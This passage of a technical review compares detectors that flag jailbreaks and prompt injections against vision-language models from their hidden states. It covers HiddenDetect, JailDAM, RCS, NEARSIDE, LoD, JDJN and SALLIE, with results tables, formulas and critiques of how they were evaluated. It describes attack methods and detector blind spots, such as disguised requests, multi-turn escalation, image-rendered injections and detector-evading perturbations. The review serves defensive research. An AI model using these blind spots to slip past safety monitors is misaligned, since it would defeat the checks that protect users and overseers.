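| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 37.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.9 | 68.7 | 57.1 |

On LLaVA, the AUROC is close to the original average. This is less of a confirmation than it looks, because more than half of both the attacks and the benign inputs come from XSTest and FigTxt, which the original study also used. The false positive rates are far too high for practical use. In the earlier example with 100 attacks among 100,000 prompts, the Qwen2.5-VL detector would catch about 85 attacks and flag about 37,000 harmless prompts. (The InternVL3 figures may contain an error. The published accuracy is 62.5%, but the two rates in the table imply about 55%.)

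*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested HiddenDetect on five other attacks. MML disguises the request and has the model decode it by combining image and text. JOOD alters the input so that it looks unlike the data used in safety training. VAJM and UMK optimise the input using the model's weights. HADES is the collection described earlier. The table gives the AUROC for each attack against benign questions from SEED-Bench, a general image benchmark. The last column gives the average AUROC when the benign questions come from a newer version of MM-Vet instead.

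| Model | MML | JOOD | HADES | VAJM | UMK | Average | Average, MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.453 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.337 | 0.851 | 0.915 | 0.744 | 0.533 | 0.676 | 0.816 |
| CogVLM | 0.913 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.941 | 0.820 |

On LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, MML attacks usually scored lower than benign inputs. The model may not have decoded the request by the end of the prompt, so it would not yet have any harmful content to associate with refusal words. GradSafe perfectly separated the same MML attacks from benign inputs on LLaVA, so the two do differ inside the model, though the difference may only reflect their format.

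A detector with a good AUROC can also fail completely at a strict threshold. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) chose thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of benign inputs in a validation set. On the test set, HiddenDetect caught 83% of text jailbreaks, with 2% false positives on text, but none of the FigStep images. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which describes the same detector as Liang and colleagues' paper, fixed the false positive rate at 1% and found that HiddenDetect's detection rate varied greatly between attacks.

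### Why the results differ

Part of the variation comes from the benign inputs. When Liang and colleagues replaced SEED-Bench with MM-Vet v2 and kept the attacks the same, the average AUROC rose by 0.14 on Qwen2.5-VL and fell by 0.12 on CogVLM. With SEED-Bench, HiddenDetect did much better on LLaVA than on Qwen2.5-VL, but with MM-Vet v2 it did about equally well on both.

This can't explain the gap on FigStep, because Jiang and colleagues and Nian and colleagues both used MM-Vet. The model and the threshold can't explain it either, since both groups used the same 7B model and AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The remaining possibilities are the choice of FigStep images, the prompt format, and implementation details. The layer range is a good candidate, because FigStep detection fell to chance with the wrong layers in the original ablation. A re-test with a poorly chosen range could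 easily score 0.577. Nian and colleagues also got 0.862 on FigStep with LLaVA 13B, which suggests that something went wrong in the 7B run or that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

HiddenDetect also did worse on Qwen models than on LLaVA, both in the original study and in Hua and colleagues' mixed test, and its list of refusal words may be the reason. Jiang and colleagues published a single list of English words and did much of their analysis on LLaVA. Qwen models were also trained on a lot of Chinese text, so their middle layers may represent refusal with tokens that are not on the list. Building a new list for each model would test this. Weak safety training is a less convincing explanation, because LLaVA's refusals are not especially reliable and HiddenDetect works fairly well on it.

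Relying on output words may also lead HiddenDetect to use layers too late in the network. Hua and colleagues measured how far apart the hidden states of harmful and benign prompts were at each layer. In LLaVA, the separation was greatest at layers 13 to 16, which overlap HiddenDetect's range of 16 to 29 only at layer 16. Their measure also predicted the performance of their own detectors better than HiddenDetect's layer score did. So the difference between harmful and benign prompts seems to be clearest before the logit lens can turn it into refusal words.

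## Scoring a prompt by its distance from benign and malicious examples

A detector can compare a new prompt's hidden state with those of known benign and malicious prompts, without translating any of them into words. Hua and colleagues built such a detector, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), after finding a fault in an earlier one called JailDAM.

### A detector trained only on benign inputs

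JailDAM, by Nian and colleagues, does not use the VLM's hidden states, so it also works with closed models. GPT-4o first turns a list of banned topics into short phrases, such as "phishing attempts" and "data breaches" for privacy. CLIP, a separate model that maps images and texts to vectors, converts each phrase into a vector. JailDAM then computes how closely a prompt's text and image match each phrase,

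Z = softmax(E Pᵀ / √d),

where E is the CLIP vector of the text or image, the rows of P are the phrase vectors, and d is the number of entries in each vector. An autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it) learns to reproduce these match scores for benign prompts only. If it reconstructs a new prompt's scores badly, the prompt is unlike the benign ones it knows, and JailDAM flags it.

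JailDAM also updates its stored phrases during use. When a prompt strongly matches one of them, JailDAM takes the prompt's vector, subtracts what the closest phrases already account for, and replaces the least-used phrase with the remainder. Nian and colleagues report that these updates raised the AUROC on MM-SafetyBench from 0.904 to 0.947. Across three attack collections the AUROC was 0.955, but the benign inputs in every test came from MM-Vet.

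Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM's autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet and tested it on the other 20% and the attacks in MM-SafetyBench, which gave an AUROC of 0.913. The AUROC fell to 0.706 when they added two kinds of benign input that the autoencoder had not seen, questions about medical images and plain text instructions. The medical images caused the drop. JailDAM uses reconstruction error to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and the medical images had a higher mean error (0.166) than the attacks (0.158) or the familiar benign inputs (0.099).

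The re-test may be slightly unfair to JailDAM because it may have left out the updating step. Hua and colleagues do not mention that step, and their 0.913 is close to the 0.904 that Nian and colleagues got without it. But the updating is meant to cover new kinds of attack, and it probably would not help the detector recognize X-rays as harmless.

RCS addresses this problem by measuring a prompt's distance from malicious examples as well as benign ones. Hua and colleagues first tried this on JailDAM by training a second autoencoder on attacks and using the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. On their harder test set from the previous section, the AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915. Both versions used CLIP vectors, so the gain came from adding malicious examples rather than from better features.

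### Choosing a layer and learning a projection

RCS makes the same comparison with the VLM's last-token states. To choose a layer, Hua and colleagues used SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of benign and malicious text prompts with similar content. Because the prompts in a pair are so alike, topic and wording should contribute little to the difference between the groups. At each layer they computed three measures, rescaled them and took the average:

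- the width of the gap that a linear classifier can leave between the two groups;
- the silhouette, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a prompt's mean distance to its own group and b its mean distance to the other group;
- the distance between the group means, divided by the average distance within the groups.

These measures can disagree. In the earlier four-point example, with benign points (1, 4) and (1, −4) and harmful points (3, 4) and (3, −4), a flat boundary separates the groups with a gap of 2. But points in the same group lie 8 apart and the group means lie 2 apart, so the third measure is 0.25 and the silhouette of every point is −0.36. The last two measures are higher for layers where each group is compact, which suits a detector that relies on distances.

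The method selected layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The average had a correlation above 0.8 with the detectors' actual performance at each layer. Carefully pairing the benign and malicious prompts did not matter very much. With randomly chosen prompts, the top three layers for LLaVA were 17, 19 and 20.

A small neural network then projects the hidden state from 4,096 dimensions (in LLaVA) to 256. Azov and colleagues, who retrained RCS from its released code, describe a network with layers of 512, 256 and 256 units. Its training loss has two terms,

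L = α L_source + β L_safety, with α = 1 and β = 5.

The source term pulls together examples from the same dataset, and the safety term pushes the centres of the benign and malicious examples apart. The training set has 1,000 benign prompts from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and MM-Vet and 1,000 malicious prompts from AdvBench, JailBreakV-28K and a collection of DAN-style role-plays.

### Two scores

Hua and colleagues propose two ways to score a projected state z. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) treats each training dataset as a Gaussian cluster with its own mean and covariance. It takes the Mahalanobis distance D to the nearest benign cluster and subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious one:

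s_MCD(z) = minⱼ D(z, benign cluster j) − minᵢ D(z, malicious cluster i).

Even after the projection, some datasets have fewer examples than dimensions. The role-play collection has only 150, so its covariance matrix has no inverse. Hua and colleagues use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which makes the estimated matrix invertible by mixing it with a multiple of the identity matrix.

K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) uses individual examples and ordinary distance. If b is the 50th-nearest benign example and m the 50th-nearest malicious one,

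s_KCD(z) = ‖z − b‖ − ‖z − m‖.

For example, a prompt at distance 1.5 from the benign examples and 3.5 from the malicious ones scores 1.5 − 3.5 = −2 and counts as benign. A prompt at distances 4 and 1 scores 4 − 1 = 3 and counts as malicious.

Suppose a medical image lies at distance 9 from the benign examples and 10 from the malicious ones. It scores 9 − 10 = −1 and passes, whereas a detector that used only the distance from the benign examples would flag it. However, the subtraction does not guarantee that an unfamiliar input will pass. Such an input could equally well lie 10 from the benign examples and 9 from the malicious ones, and so score +1, because nothing in the training data determines which group it ends up closer to.

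Hua and colleagues justify the subtraction with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one that catches the most attacks applies a threshold to the likelihood ratio, p(z | malicious) / p(z | benign). For two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, the logarithm of this ratio is

½ (D_benign² − D_malicious²).

MCD subtracts the distances without squaring them, so it can rank prompts differently from the likelihood ratio. A prompt at distances 4 and 1 scores 3, and its log ratio is 7.5. A prompt at distances 10 and 7.5 scores only 2.5, but its log ratio is 21.9. MCD is therefore not monotonically related to the likelihood ratio, although Hua and colleagues say it is. Leaving out the squares may help with unfamiliar inputs, since squaring turns a small difference between two large distances into a high score. In any case, the lemma requires the true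 distribution of attacks, and a new type of attack may not follow the distribution in the training data.

### Results with new types of attack

The test set contains types of attack that are missing from the training set. Hua and colleagues trained on two types of attack from JailBreakV-28K, text jailbreaks with an image attached and images related to the request, and tested on a third, FigStep. They also left optimised image perturbations out of the training set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 20 runs with different random seeds, at whichever of the selected layers had the highest AUROC.

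| Model | Score | Layer | AUROC | Attacks caught (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MCD | 16 | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 97.2 ± 1.1 | 15.2 ± 5.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | KCD | 16 | 0.977 ± 0.009 | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 10.1 ± 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MCD | 22 | 0.981 ± 0.006 | 98.2 ± 0.8 | 24.2 ± 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | KCD | 21 | 0.963 ± 0.035 | 96.1 ± 2.7 | 17.8 ± 7.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | MCD | 21 | 0.962 ± 0.006 | 95.2 ± 0.6 | 17.0 ± 2.7 |
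| InternVL3-8B | KCD | 20 | 0.930 ± 0.036 | 97.0 ± 1.6 | 21.6 ± 5.6 |

Both scores beat HiddenDetect on all three models, with the largest gains on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. On LLaVA, MCD has nearly the same false positive rate as HiddenDetect but catches 97% of the attacks instead of 80%.

The false positive rates vary a lot between runs. KCD on LLaVA averaged 10.1%, but its best run had 1.7%. For MCD on LLaVA, the AUROC hardly changed between runs while the false positive rate had a standard deviation of 5 points, so the order of the prompts is stable but the threshold falls in a different place each time. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the projection network, which they say has about a million weights and only 2,000 training examples, so the random starting weights greatly affect the results.

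The learned projection worked better than PCA, though only slightly on LLaVA. MCD's AUROC on LLaVA was 0.986 with the learned projection, 0.962 with the best PCA version and 0.950 with the full hidden state. On InternVL3 the figures were 0.950, 0.885 and 0.810. With the full hidden state on InternVL3, MCD classified only 51% of inputs correctly, probably because 1,000 examples per class are far too few to estimate covariances in thousands of dimensions.

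RCS adds little computing time. LLaVA took 0.638 seconds to process a prompt. KCD added 0.026 seconds (4%) to this, and MCD added 0.036 seconds (5.5%). The detector runs before the model generates its first word, so blocking an attack also saves the time of generating an answer.

### Attacks spread over several messages

RCS failed on SafeMTData, a collection of conversations that begin with harmless-looking requests and become more harmful with each message. Hua and colleagues report an accuracy of 11.2% on these attacks when the training set contained no such conversations. The detectors flag benign inputs at about the same rate, so they essentially could not recognise these attacks.

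Adding 5 to 10 of the conversations to the training set greatly improved the detector without much loss of precision on the original test data. A developer who discovers a new attack could therefore update the detector quickly. But the extra training examples come from the same collection as the test conversations, so the detector may have learned to recognise long conversations that drift in this way, whether or not they are harmful. Testing it on harmless conversations of the same form would show whether it had.

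Hua and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the quick recovery. To estimate the score to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the detector needs about

n ≥ C (r + 1) / ε² · log(2K / δ)

examples of each type of attack, where r is the number of dimensions the attack's cluster occupies and K is the number of malicious clusters. With r = 2, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and K = 1, this gives 44C. They did not measure the constant C. They note that values between 0.1 and 0.3 would match the results, so the formula is consistent with recovery after a handful of examples but does not predict it.

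### Harm or dataset?

A detector can reach a high AUROC by recognising harm, or only by telling which dataset a prompt came from. Hua and colleagues checked this with FLAVA, a general image and text model introduced in *FLAVA* (2021) and unrelated to the VLMs under attack. In the older kind of test, which compares an attack collection with a single benign dataset, a detector using FLAVA's embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.977. The attacks and benign inputs were so different that a detector did not need the target model's hidden states. High scores on similar tests, including JailDAM's own, are therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises harm.

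On the harder test set, logistic regression on FLAVA's embeddings reached only 0.617. Hua and colleagues say this proves that detection needs the target model's internals. Their own results contradict this, because the version of JailDAM with two autoencoders reached 0.915 using only CLIP, which has no training to refuse requests either. The target's hidden states do seem to add something, since RCS reached 0.986 on LLaVA. But LLaVA's language model also understands text far better than FLAVA or CLIP does. A fairer comparison would use a language model of the same size without safety training. (Kadali and Papalexakis's text-only classifiers worked on such models too.)

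The harder test prevents a detector from memorising the test datasets, but part of the confound remains because every training dataset is either entirely benign or entirely malicious, so a prompt's source determines its label. The source term in the loss trains the projection to group prompts by source, and MCD scores a new prompt by which of these groups it most resembles.

It is not easy to remove information about a prompt's source without making detection worse. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used only the hidden states of text-only models to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, with 89% accuracy. Deleting the 16 directions that best predicted the source made detection on unseen datasets slightly worse, while deleting random directions made no difference. This suggests that some of the directions that predict the source also carry information about harm.

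Hua and colleagues' ablations roughly indicate how much RCS depends on the source labels. In a separate set of runs on LLaVA, MCD had an AUROC of 0.906 with only the source term, 0.924 with only the safety term and 0.988 with both. Either term alone did worse than no projection (0.950). KCD without the projection uses no source labels but still reached 0.961 on LLaVA, so explicit clustering by source cannot explain most of the performance there. On InternVL3, the same version reached only 0.846.

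The format of the inputs could still reveal which ones are attacks. The benign test images are everyday photographs, and MM-Vet's images are mostly ordinary pictures with questions. The FigStep attacks contain words drawn in the image, and some of the training attacks probably do too. XSTest's text prompts are a better test because the safe and unsafe ones are deliberately similar, so an AUROC for XSTest alone would be more informative than the pooled figure. FigTxt is less useful here because Jiang and colleagues took its malicious prompts from FigStep and constructed the benign ones separately.

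Another ablation suggests that RCS detects more than format. When Hua and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead of using the last one, the AUROC at layer 16 of LLaVA fell to about 0.73, even though the average should still contain plenty of information about the prompt's format and style. The signal that carries over to new datasets seems to be concentrated at the last token, just before the model answers.

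### False alarms when attacks are rare

About half of the test inputs are attacks. In real use the share would be much smaller, and most alarms would be false. If a fraction p of prompts are attacks, and the detector catches a fraction t of them with a false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

p t / (p t + (1 − p) f).

For MCD on LLaVA, t is 0.972 and f is 0.152. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, this gives

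0.000972 / (0.000972 + 0.151848) = 0.0064,

so about 0.6% of the alarms are real, or one in 157. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would turn away 15% of its legitimate requests.

Hua and colleagues reply that a developer can set the threshold on validation data to keep the false positive rate below 1%, and that an AUROC near 0.99 means the detector would still catch most attacks. Even if it caught 97.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, only about 9% of its alarms would be for actual attacks. That might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check by a slower system.

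However, the AUROC does not guarantee such a high detection rate. If 1.4% of benign inputs scored higher than every attack and the rest scored lower than every attack, the AUROC would be 0.986, the same as MCD's, but the detector would catch no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. This is an extreme case, and RCS probably does much better, but confirming that would require measuring its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

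A threshold set on validation data may also fail on unfamiliar benign inputs, the problem RCS was meant to solve. In tests by Azov and colleagues, HiddenDetect flagged far more benign text prompts than its threshold was set to allow.

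## Detecting adversarial images and attacks absent from training

RCS can catch types of attack that are missing from its training set, but it is still trained on examples of other attacks. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so a detector is more useful if it depends less on the attacks its developers collected. Four more detectors use different information from the hidden states: a single direction, a profile of safety probabilities across layers, a small set of coordinates, and the labels of the nearest known examples.

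### A single attacking direction

*Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NEARSIDE, the oldest of the four methods. It covers only adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with an optimised perturbation. Huang, Zhu and colleagues first built a dataset called RADAR, because the largest earlier collection they found had 200 examples. They took photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and ran 5,000 optimisation steps on each to make LLaVA or MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce a harmful text. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale of 255.

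Each RADAR example combines one query with a clean and an adversarial version of the same photograph. Huang and colleagues kept an example only if two judge models both rated the answer harmless with the clean version and harmful with the adversarial one. This left 2,000 examples per model, split into one training set and three test sets of 500 each.

NEARSIDE uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer. It computes an attacking direction by subtracting the mean state of the clean training inputs from the mean state of their adversarial versions, then scores a new input by projecting its state onto that direction. The threshold is the average score of all the training inputs, which is halfway between the means of the two groups. If clean inputs scored 2 on average and adversarial ones 6, NEARSIDE would flag anything above 4.

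The researchers also tested whether a direction from one model can detect attacks in another. They fitted a linear map between the two models' hidden states, using 5,000 benign inputs and no attacks on the second model. The table gives accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 50.

| Source of test queries | LLaVA, own direction | LLaVA, MiniGPT-4's direction | MiniGPT-4, own direction | MiniGPT-4, LLaVA's direction |
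|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmful conversations) | 84.4 | 64.3 | 99.4 | 77.8 |
| D-corpus (derogatory sentences) | 94.0 | 69.4 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Harm-Data (harmful requests) | 71.0 | 74.7 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

The average is 83.1% for LLaVA and 93.5% for MiniGPT-4 when each model uses its own direction. The weak result on Harm-Data is mostly due to the threshold. NEARSIDE caught only 43% of those attacks on LLaVA, with about 1% false positives. A lower threshold would have caught 88% with about 7% false positives, but Huang and colleagues found that threshold using the test data.

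The transfer works moderately well but depends on the linear map. Without the map, accuracy on LLaVA fell to 51–54%. Both language models descend from Meta's Llama models, though, so this is an easy case for transfer.

Because the two versions of an example share a query and a photograph, the detector can't succeed by recognising a topic or a format. But the filtering keeps only clean inputs that lead to harmless answers and adversarial inputs that lead to harmful ones. At the top layer, just before the first word of the answer, the direction could therefore reflect whether the model is about to refuse or comply, rather than whether the input is an attack. The detector might then flag an ordinary question as an attack because the model is about to answer it. RADAR can't rule this out, because all its queries come from collections of harmful text.

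Fainter perturbations are harder to detect. When Huang and colleagues halved the permitted pixel change, NEARSIDE detected 70% of 100 new attacks, compared with 98% when they removed the limit. They present the method as a demonstration on the type of attack they studied, and note that RADAR may not cover every kind of harm.

### Safety probabilities across layers

Learning to Detect (LoD), the detector that Liang and colleagues compared with HiddenDetect, uses no attacks in training. Its first stage trains on undisguised harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless questions about photographs from GQA. An image generator made a matching picture for every text, so a picture's source doesn't indicate whether its text is harmful.

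At each layer, LoD trains a linear probe on the last-token state, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs. It keeps the layers where the probe is over 90% accurate on held-out inputs, and joins their probabilities of "unsafe" into a vector S with one entry per layer. The second stage works like JailDAM: an autoencoder learns to reproduce this vector for 320 safe inputs only, and the score of a new input is the reconstruction error,

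δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²,

where Ŝ is the reconstruction. For example, suppose LoD keeps three layers and safe inputs have probabilities near zero in all of them. An attack that looks unsafe in the first two layers but fairly safe in the last might give S = (0.7, 0.8, 0.2). If the autoencoder returns (0.1, 0.1, 0), the error is 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.89. An ordinary question with S = (0.1, 0.1, 0) and reconstruction (0.1, 0, 0) has an error of 0.01.

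Detection relies on attacks leaving a trace in the middle layers even when the model complies. On average they did, with "unsafe" probabilities between those of safe inputs and undisguised harmful requests.

The table gives LoD's AUROC for the five attacks from the HiddenDetect re-test, with two different sources of benign questions.

| Model | Benign inputs | MML | JOOD | HADES | VAJM | UMK | Average |
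|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | SEED-Bench | 1.0000 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MM-Vet v2 | 0.9706 | 0.9636 | 0.9989 | 0.9958 | 0.9703 | 0.9798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SEED-Bench | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-Vet v2 | 0.9355 | 0.9877 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 | 0.9882 | 0.9820 |
| CogVLM | SEED-Bench | 1.0000 | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
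| CogVLM | MM-Vet v2 | 0.8912 | 0.9657 | 0.9973 | 0.9939 | 0.9903 | 0.9677 |

For comparison, Liang and colleagues report an average of 0.7303 on LLaVA for GradSafe-Adapt, a version of GradSafe that learns from labelled examples. All five of its LLaVA scores are identical to those for the original GradSafe, while on the other two models the versions differ by more than 0.09 on average, so one of the two LLaVA rows is probably a copying error. The average also includes a score of 0.056 on UMK, where GradSafe ranked almost every attack below the benign inputs.

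The near-perfect averages for LoD depend on SEED-Bench. Its questions about pictures resemble the GQA questions that taught the autoencoder what is normal, whereas MM-Vet v2 has more varied tasks. The AUROC is still high with MM-Vet v2, but the false alarms would be a problem. On LLaVA, Liang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.075, using a third benign collection. The mean error on MM-Vet v2 is 0.107, which is above the threshold, and the largest is 0.747. Even if every flagged input had the largest error and every other input sat exactly at the threshold, the flagged share p would have to satisfy

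0.747p + 0.075(1 − p) = 0.107,

which gives p = 0.048. So LoD would flag at least 5% of these harmless questions, and probably many more.

LoD may also be detecting unusual prompts rather than harm. AdvBench texts are instructions and GQA texts are short questions about a picture, so a probe could tell them apart by style. The probes reach 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, compared with about the tenth in text-only models. Liang and colleagues suggest that visual information makes the safety concept emerge earlier, but the early accuracy could equally mean that the two sets are easy to separate. Errors for MML attacks on LLaVA fall in a narrow range, from 0.44 to 0.54, perhaps because the attacks share a long set of decoding instructions. Testing LoD on harmless requests in the same format would show whether it responds to the instructions or to the harm.

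The probes are essential to the method. When the researchers gave the autoencoder the raw hidden states instead, the average AUROC was between 0.15 and 0.48 on the three models, below chance. When they kept the probes but replaced the autoencoder with a simple threshold at each layer, the average AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.88.

The newer version of *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* adds a sixth attack and reports lower averages of 0.982 on LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM. These are close to the earlier MM-Vet v2 results and give a better idea of how well the method works. GradSafe still does better on MML in all three models. Liang and colleagues warn that a new model design may require adapting the detector, and acknowledge that they did not test attackers who deliberately manipulate the hidden states.

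### Neurons that keep a jailbreak going

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, first tested detectors that read a single layer, training a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states with one attack collection and one benign collection. Nearly every classifier was almost 100% accurate on new examples from those two collections. But on Janus-Pro-7B, every layer's classifier fell below 80% on at least one of the six test collections, and results were similar on three other models.

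They blamed irrelevant information in the hidden states and the narrow view from a single layer. Their detector, JDJN, therefore selects a few coordinates from each of several layers. It calls these coordinates JailNeurons, and finds them by asking which ones to suppress so that a successful jailbreak turns into a refusal. If o is a layer's output, the method replaces it with

(1 − m) ⊙ o,

where m is a mask with one value between 0 and 1 per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With o = (2, −1, 3) and m = (0, 0.9, 0), the result is (2, −0.1, 3), so the mask has almost switched off the second coordinate. Training adjusts m to minimise

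λ‖m‖₁ + L("Sorry"),

where L is low when the model is likely to begin with "Sorry", and the first term penalises large masks. On LLaVA-1.5, coordinates with a mask value above 0.4 count as JailNeurons. They make up less than 2% of the total.

Earlier work on "safety neurons" looked for the parts of a model that make it refuse ordinary harmful requests. JailNeurons are the parts whose removal restores a refusal that the jailbreak prevented. Gan and colleagues treat the two as distinct sets but don't measure how much they overlap.

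To test the causal role of the JailNeurons, they switched them off in one layer at a time. The probability of "Sorry" on successful jailbreaks rose from almost zero to about 0.2 on Janus-Pro and to between 0.25 and 0.46 on LLaVA. Switching off five times as many random coordinates left it at 0.005 or less. The rise was partly expected, because the masks were trained to produce it. More informatively, coordinates found using only JailBreakV-28K attacks also raised the probability to between 0.18 and 0.30 on JAMLLM, a collection of optimised images. The test included no harmless requests, so the masks might make the model apologise whatever the user asks, as adding the refusal direction does in text-only models.

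To detect jailbreaks, JDJN takes the JailNeurons from every fifth layer in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and from every third layer in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. It joins their values and trains a linear classifier on them. The main version is trained on JailBreakV-28K attacks and benign MM-Vet questions. The table shows the percentage of successful jailbreaks it caught, with the threshold set to allow at most 5% false positives on MM-Vet.

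| Model | Training attacks | JailBreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailBreakV-28K | 99.7 | 100 | 94.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 73.2 | 100 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | JailBreakV-28K | 99.6 | 100 | 85.3 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | FigStep | 83.8 | 100 | 77.6 |

HiddenDetect caught 34% of the JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA in the same comparison. The variety of attacks in the training set matters for JDJN, since its detection rate for JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA nearly halves when it is trained on FigStep alone.

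Choosing which coordinates to use mainly reduces false alarms. On LLaVA, the main version of JDJN flagged 1.9% of ordinary text prompts, while the same classifier with all coordinates flagged 44%. A version with PCA instead of the mask flagged 63%. The benign training data also affect false alarms. When MM-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, replaced MM-Vet, JDJN flagged 35% of the text prompts. Gan and colleagues suggest that it had learned superficial cues such as the answer format.

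Even the main version flagged 17% of the prompts in XSTest and 39% of those in OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Gan and colleagues fairly call these stress tests rather than everyday use, but one false alarm they cite is an ordinary request to list key events of World War II.

They also optimised images to jailbreak the model while keeping the detector's features close to those of the original picture, and JDJN still caught 90% of these attacks. This was probably not the strongest possible attack, because they chose the setting that reduced the combined loss most, and it gave evasion a weight of only 0.01.

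### Jailbreaks and prompt injections together

A prompt injection is text that tries to override the instructions of an application's developer, for example through a web page that the model reads for the user. The request may be harmless in itself, so a detector that looks for dangerous topics could miss it. SALLIE, by Azov and colleagues, checks text and images for both injections and jailbreaks without generating any of the answer.

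It stores the last-token states of about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples at every layer. For a new prompt, it finds the k most similar stored states at each layer and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers,

p = (1/L) Σ (malicious neighbours at layer ℓ) / k,

where L is the number of layers in the range. With five neighbours and three layers, of which 4, 3 and 5 are malicious, the score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.8.

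Azov and colleagues chose the layer range, the threshold and k separately for each model and for text and images. As in their test of HiddenDetect, they allowed at most 0.1% false positives on validation data. For text, the best layers were in the first half of Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3.5-vision and the second half of SmolVLM2-2.2B. For images, the best range in Gemma-3-4B was in the second half. The table gives test results in per cent.

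| Model | Text jailbreaks caught | Text injections caught | FigStep caught | Image injections caught | False positives, text | False positives, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 61 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 75 | 76 | 68 | 6.0 | 0 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 70 | 24 | 0 | 41 | 0.2 | 0 |

The false positive rate on images for Phi-3.5 is about a hundred times the target. Tuning had set the threshold at 0.06, so SALLIE flagged an image input if as few as 6% of its neighbours were malicious. SALLIE did better when it used settings shared between models and only the threshold was tuned. It then caught 98% of the image attacks on Phi-3.5, with no false alarms among 460 benign inputs. On Gemma-4-E2B, which was not used to choose the shared settings, the same approach caught 96% with three false alarms.

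Average detection rates hide some complete failures. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99% of the injections in one image collection but none of the 140 in Astra, whose text Azov and colleagues had rendered as images. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens, instead of using only the last token's, caught 76% of the Astra attacks, so Gemma-3's hidden states contain a usable signal. But this method also flagged more than 80% of benign text prompts.

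The researchers asked GPT-4.1 Mini whether each input was an attack, and it caught 87% of all attacks with almost no false positives. SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught 80% with 5% false positives. SALLIE avoids the computation needed to generate a verdict, but searching its stored examples can take longer than the model takes to process the prompt. Azov and colleagues list the need for representative calibration data as a limitation and leave conversations with several messages to future work.

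### What counts as unseen

The four tests differ greatly in what they hold out from training. NEARSIDE trains on adversarial images and is tested on others made with the same optimisation method, but with new photographs and harmful texts. Apart from the small test with other perturbation sizes, its results show that the direction carries over to new examples of a known attack.

FigStep is less new to JDJN than JAMLLM is, although both columns are supposed to show unseen attacks. JailBreakV-28K already includes some FigStep samples, and 96% of the JailNeurons found with FigStep on LLaVA are also found with JailBreakV-28K. The main version's perfect score on FigStep is therefore not evidence of how well it detects new attacks. JAMLLM is a better test because its images are made by optimisation, which the training attacks do not use.

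The attacks in SALLIE's test differ in how closely they resemble its training data. The text injections are new examples from the same source as the training injections. FigStep may partly resemble the training data, since SALLIE also trains on image attacks from JailBreakV-28K. The Astra images use a layout absent from the training data, and SALLIE's detection rate on them ranges from 100% on Phi-3.5 to 0% on Gemma-3.

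LoD has the strictest restriction on training data, because it uses no jailbreaks before the test. It does use explicit harmful requests with matching pictures, and HADES attacks have much the same form. With MM-Vet v2 as the benign data, HADES was the easiest of the five attacks to detect on LLaVA and CogVLM. MML, which disguises the request, was the hardest to detect on CogVLM and Qwen2.5-VL.

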